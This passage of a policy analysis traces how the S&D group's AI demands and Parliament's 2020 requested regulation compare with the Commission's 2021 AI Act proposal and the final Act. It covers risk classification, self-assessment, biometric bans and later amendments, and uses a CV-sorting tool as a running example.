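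The S&D wanted Renew's committee to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted it to cover digital policy more broadly. Petitjean and Fontana linked the dispute to work that other committees had already begun, including work on the future law on digital services. A broad remit would have given a committee chaired by Renew a say in subjects that other groups' rapporteurs were already handling. The talks had more or less stalled by May, and the committee, AIDA, did not begin work until September. Its full name mentions both AI and a "Digital Age", which partly reflects both positions.

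Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, chaired AIDA. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of the S&D, was a vice-chair. García del Blanco and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D, also sat on the committee.

AIDA could write only non-legislative own-initiative reports, so it could not request a law, which García del Blanco had just done through the Legal Affairs Committee. The S&D could use AIDA to win support for its ideas, but would need another committee to turn them into legislation.

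### The group's priorities in November 2020

In November 2020, a month after the plenary vote, the S&D Group's paper *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* set out what the group wanted from AIDA. It restated much of the October resolution, including binding ethical rules, checks before use and the European certificate. It also went beyond the resolution, which gives some idea of what the group wanted when it did not have to bargain.

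Members again called for the agency, writing that they believed in its "added value", the same test that García del Blanco had set in May. They wanted it to coordinate the EU's approach, with binding guidelines for putting the ethical principles into practice. The S&D had evidently accepted its loss on the agency to secure a majority, without changing its mind.

The group didn't try to reverse the other two concessions in the same way. It wanted safeguards "proportional to the degree of risk", which was compatible with concentrating duties on high-risk AI. It didn't repeat the demand that people be able to regain control at any time, but it wanted a permanent human review mechanism for every AI system. The review was meant to let people adapt a system when its data or surroundings changed. The mechanism would have covered far more AI than the human oversight in October's Article 7.

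The most novel proposal was an "AI tax", which could pay for social protection for workers who suddenly lost their jobs because of AI. The S&D also wanted workers to share in productivity gains through better pay and conditions. In 2017, other groups had blocked Mady Delvaux's attempt to open a debate on lost jobs. Members did not specify who would pay the AI tax, at what rate, or how to establish that AI had caused a job loss. They wrote only that such a tax "could be used", so it was closer to an idea for discussion than a demand.

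The S&D also proposed letting people refuse to be subject to an automated system "in certain circumstances". The October text offered job applicants remedies only after software had treated them unfairly. A right to refuse would have let them ask for a human decision before any harm occurred. But the group didn't specify the circumstances, and the proposal's value depended on them. If an employer could reject anyone who refused the software, few applicants would use the right.

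The group wanted a complete ban on "killer robots", much as Parliament already did. The S&D went further by calling on the EU to lead efforts to ban uses of AI that "may cause breaches of fundamental and human rights". Read literally, that could cover most of the high-risk uses that Parliament had just agreed to regulate, including recruitment, since almost any of them may lead to discrimination. The group can't have meant to ban them all, because it wanted the same kinds of AI to be checked and certified. It also wrote that companies should ultimately avoid profiling people and giving users scores.

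It was more cautious about biometric recognition. Members warned that misuse could directly threaten democracy, but instead of a ban they asked that its use be necessary, proportionate and respectful of fundamental rights. This was consistent with what García del Blanco had negotiated in October.

Several less prominent demands would have filled gaps in the October text. The S&D wanted sanctions as well as redress, and it opposed undue surveillance and abusive practices in personnel management. It also wanted people to receive personalised services and targeted advertising only if they opted in. These demands were more practical than the AI tax because lawmakers could have added them to the existing draft without designing a new policy.

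Axel Voss, who had tried to remove the agency from García del Blanco's draft, became the rapporteur for AIDA's final report. Parliament adopted that report on 3 May 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the committee could have anticipated or influenced the proposal only through its earlier hearings and discussions.

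## How much of this appeared in the Commission's proposal of April 2021?

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and presented it partly as an answer to Parliament. The *Explanatory Memorandum* notes that Parliament's 2020 resolution came with the text of a regulation. It states that the proposal "takes into account" this resolution, in accordance with von der Leyen's pledge, and repeats her conditions of proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making. It does not explain, article by article, what the Commission used or rejected from Parliament's text.

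The Commission kept the pledge by proposing a law, as Parliament had asked. But the proposal differed from the regulation Parliament had requested on several points that mattered to people affected by AI, above all on who would check high-risk systems. The table also includes the White Paper of February 2020, because a feature the Commission had already published there is poor evidence of Parliament's influence.

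| Issue | White Paper, February 2020 | Requested regulation, October 2020 | Commission's proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Excluded | Included as high-risk | Excluded |
| What makes AI high-risk | Risky sector and risky use, with exceptions | Listed sector and listed use, plus an authority's risk assessment | Safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use |
| Who assesses it | Possibly independent bodies | National authority | The provider, for most listed uses |
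| Proof of compliance | Voluntary label for other AI | European certificate of ethical compliance | CE marking |
| Human oversight | Required | Required at all times, with control regained "when needed" | Required, with a way to stop the system |
| Biometric identification in public places | High-risk, with a public debate to follow | Public authorities only, under conditions | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions |
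| Banned practices | None | None | Four kinds |
| Environmental duties | None | Assessment by the authority | Voluntary codes |
| Individual redress | General aim | Right to seek redress, and complaints | No new right |
| Fines | None specified | Left to member states | Up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU-level coordination | Cooperation between national authorities | The Commission, other EU bodies or both | European Artificial Intelligence Board |

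### What counted as high-risk?

The Commission dropped the two-part test of sector and use, which Parliament had adopted from the White Paper. Under the proposal, AI was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as certain machinery or medical devices. It was also high-risk if its purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses that mainly affect fundamental rights. Burri and von Bothmer considered this definition rather broad in *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

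The Commission no longer required a high-risk use to have a matching sector, which avoided the puzzles in Parliament's annex. Its proposal also covered more of working life. Besides recruitment, Annex III included software that monitors workers, allocates their tasks or informs decisions about promotion and dismissal, most of which Parliament's list had probably missed. This suited the S&D, but the group deserves little credit for it, because the Commission had already promised in its White Paper to treat AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk.

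In other areas, the Commission's proposal covered less than Parliament's. Annex III had no entry for political campaigns, and the proposal excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes. It also would not have applied directly to cars or aircraft. The Commission would only have had to take the proposal's requirements into account when writing later rules under the laws for those products. Parliament had listed automated driving as a high-risk use, subject to all the duties for that category.

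The Commission also considered binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk, which would have come close to García del Blanco's spring draft. It chose instead to regulate high-risk AI and let companies with other AI systems join voluntary codes of conduct. Outside the high-risk category it kept only a few transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Parliament's Article 5, which required all AI to respect fundamental rights, had no direct counterpart in the proposal.

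Some of the other duties Parliament had proposed became voluntary. Parliament had wanted environmental assessment and social responsibility to be binding for high-risk AI. The European Commission instead suggested that codes of conduct could include commitments on environmental sustainability, accessibility and the diversity of development teams.

### Why could companies assess themselves?

The requested regulation would have required a public authority to examine every high-risk system and issue a certificate. For the uses in Annex III, the Commission's proposal would leave most of this work to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider would test the system, write the technical documentation, declare that the system met the requirements and attach the CE marking, which manufacturers already put on toys and many other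 products to declare that the products comply with EU law.

The main exception was remote biometric identification. In its memorandum, the Commission promised a third-party assessment for these systems, but Article 43 of the proposal let providers assess their own systems if they fully applied the relevant European standards. AI inside products such as medical devices would go through any outside check those products already needed.

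The Commission justified trusting providers on practical grounds, saying that the sector was innovative, regulation was at an early stage, and few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. It expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision, depending on the state's existing authorities, while Parliament's system would have required far more.

Companies had also asked for something like this. The consultation on the White Paper drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from businesses and their associations. Of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement, more than half wanted companies to assess high-risk systems themselves beforehand and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards. Business associations were especially supportive.

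The shortage of auditors was a fair objection to Parliament's plan, but it was also a problem for the Commission's, because an authority without the expertise to check a system before its sale would struggle to investigate it afterwards. Self-assessment also leaves the judgement about bias to the company that loses money if its system is found to be biased. The Commission tried to offset this with a public EU database of stand-alone high-risk systems, a duty to report serious incidents, and powers for authorities to demand documents and withdraw products.

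It also proposed real penalties, which the requested regulation lacked. A company that used a banned practice could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches, the maximum was €20 million or 4%, according to JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*. A company would therefore have had more to lose than Parliament's text guaranteed if an authority discovered that it had made a false declaration.

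### The CV-sorting tool under the Commission's text

The company outside the EU that sells CV-ranking software would again have to comply. Even if the software ran on foreign servers and sent only the ranking to the employer, the proposal would apply because the employer used that ranking in the EU.

Annex III lists recruitment, so recruitment software is high-risk without any decision by an authority. The software company is the provider. The employer is the "user", the Commission's term for roughly what Parliament had called a deployer, and the applicant is neither provider nor user.

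The Commission's proposal required the provider to set up a risk management system, examine the quality of its training data and test the software. If the data came from a firm that mostly hired men, the provider would have to look for the resulting bias and deal with it. Parliament's Article 9 would have prohibited the biased result itself, whereas the Commission left that prohibition to existing equality law.

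The provider then certifies its own work, registers the software in the EU database and starts selling it. This would be faster than waiting for an authority to decide, and the provider would not need a separate decision in each member state. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the software and have people oversee it. Those people must be able to disregard the ranking or stop the system.

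The applicant gains little from the proposal. Its transparency duties for software that interacts with people don't cover a tool that only reads CVs. An applicant could find the product in the database but couldn't learn from it which employers used it. Even an applicant who discovered the ranking would have no new right to complain to the authority or seek redress. The Commission expected documentation and strong controls after sale to make redress under existing law effective. That would help someone who had already brought a discrimination case much more than someone who didn't know they could bring one.

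### Facial recognition and other bans

The Commission proposed a list of banned practices, which neither the White Paper nor the requested regulation contained. The list covered harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques, harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, general-purpose social scoring by public authorities, and "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places.

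Police could still use live facial recognition to search for specific victims of crime, such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious criminal cases. They would need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, except in urgent cases. García del Blanco's Article 12 did not require permission, and its condition of "substantial public interest" was much looser.

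Each member state could decide in its own law whether to allow these exceptions. Burri and von Bothmer thought that if the EU had the power to ban biometric recognition, it should also have the power to regulate the details of the exception, even on grounds of public security.

The Commission was more permissive elsewhere. Its ban did not cover police searches of recorded footage or facial recognition by private companies. MEPs had meant to reserve the technology for public authorities, but under the proposal a shop could scan its customers' faces if the system met the high-risk requirements and the GDPR allowed it.

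### Did Parliament influence the Commission?

The memorandum is the most direct evidence that Parliament's work influenced the proposal, but the Commission had a reason to give Parliament generous credit. Presenting the proposal as an answer to Parliament had no drawback for the Commission and helped von der Leyen keep her pledge. Officials also said the proposal fulfilled her separate promise to legislate on AI, which she made before García del Blanco's report.

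They named other sources for specific provisions. They wrote that the requirements for high-risk AI derived from the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published on the same day, traces the proposal's history through the expert group, the White Paper and the public consultation. It says that Parliament and the European Council, where national leaders meet, had both repeatedly called for legislation. The European Council had asked in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI.

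In a footnote to the same document, the European Commission observed that Parliament had "also proposed" separating high-risk AI from other AI, and had included recruitment and creditworthiness assessments in the high-risk group. The White Paper had mentioned recruitment, but its examples did not include lending or the grading of students, which both appeared in Parliament's annex and then in Annex III. These two uses are the best candidates for direct influence, though not strong ones, because they are obvious cases of software affecting someone's life and officials could easily have thought of them on their own.

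Parliament had clearly borrowed from the Commission too. The Commission's White Paper had listed the public-sector examples in Parliament's annex, from asylum to social security, in nearly the same order. MEPs had also taken the White Paper's idea of an exhaustive list that the EU would update from time to time.

The timetable gave Parliament little chance to shape the proposal. The Commission had published an outline of its policy options in July 2020. On 16 December, eight weeks after Parliament's vote, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, discussed a full assessment of those options and gave a negative opinion. Officials revised the assessment substantially before the Board approved a new version in March 2021. They had time to add a use to a list or adjust a duty, but they had probably settled the main design before Parliament voted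 in October.

The bans are harder to attribute. In the preamble to its resolution, the European Parliament had called for mandatory measures against "practices that would undoubtedly undermine fundamental rights", but it did not name the practices or include the call in an article. At most, MEPs had shown the Commission that a majority might accept bans.

Academic accounts do not make a stronger case that Parliament influenced the proposal. Smuha moves from the White Paper to the proposal without discussing the 2020 resolution. Presno Linera (2023), in *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea*, places Parliament's resolutions between the two but does not attribute any part of the proposal to them. He dedicated the article to the rapporteur, García del Blanco, so he had no obvious reason to play down his role.

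### How did the proposal compare with the S&D's own demands?

The proposal met several of the demands the S&D had made in November 2020. It included sanctions, duties that depended on risk, and controls on software for managing staff. It did not include the AI tax, a right to refuse automated treatment, or a requirement that people opt in to targeted advertising. The proposal required checks before use, as the group had asked, but left companies to carry out most of them themselves.

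The S&D group also did not get the agency it wanted. The proposed European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring together the member states and the Commission to share good practice and give advice. It could issue recommendations but could not inspect a company or overrule a national authority. The Commission described this as a "light governance structure", which was close to what the EPP had wanted when it removed the agency from García del Blanco's draft.

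The Commission proposed tighter limits on police use of facial recognition than the S&D had requested five months earlier. S&D members then went further. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the group, took over the report on AI in criminal law that Tudor Ciuhodaru had drafted. In the resolution based on it, which Parliament adopted in October 2021, MEPs called for two measures that were not in the 2020 resolution: a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public places, and a moratorium on using facial recognition to identify anyone other than victims of crime.

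The group was also now much better placed to change the law. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing, records that Parliament chose Brando Benifei as its rapporteur on the proposal. Dragoș Tudorache of Renew later joined him. Benifei could negotiate a law that Parliament had the power to block, while García del Blanco had only been able to ask the Commission to write one.

### Which ideas returned in the AI Act?

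Parliament amended the proposal in June 2023 and reached a deal with the Council that December. The final Act of 2024 uses "deployer" where the Commission had written "user". García del Blanco's text had already used "deployer", but with a broader meaning. Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes, and a company that only sells the system is a provider.

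People can now complain to an authority if they believe someone has broken the Act, much as they could have under the requested regulation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. García del Blanco's text required the system to be explainable but did not give individuals this right. The new right is closer to the principle in Mady Delvaux's 2017 resolution that it should always be possible to give reasons for such a decision.

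Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. According to Smuha, this applies to public authorities and to organisations that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Under the requested regulation, authorities would assess risk, so the human rights assessment that the Greens' Sergey Lagodinsky proposed in 2020 is the closer precedent.

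For the person whose CV the software ranks, the most useful addition is the simpler requirement that deployers tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. MEPs had wanted something similar for recruitment in 2020 but left it out of their articles. A private employer does not normally have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, including the fundamental rights assessment and the duty to inform applicants. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not amend the articles on complaints and explanations, but the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have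 little practical effect before the classification rules apply.

A CV-sorting tool already on the market by that date can stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the tool, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Organisations that must assess fundamental rights can reuse relevant parts of the assessments they already make under data protection law.

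The same amendment moved supervision closer to what the S&D had wanted. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the CV-sorting tool were such a system, the AI Office could inspect the provider's premises, act on an applicant's complaint and impose fines. If the provider had built it on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise it.
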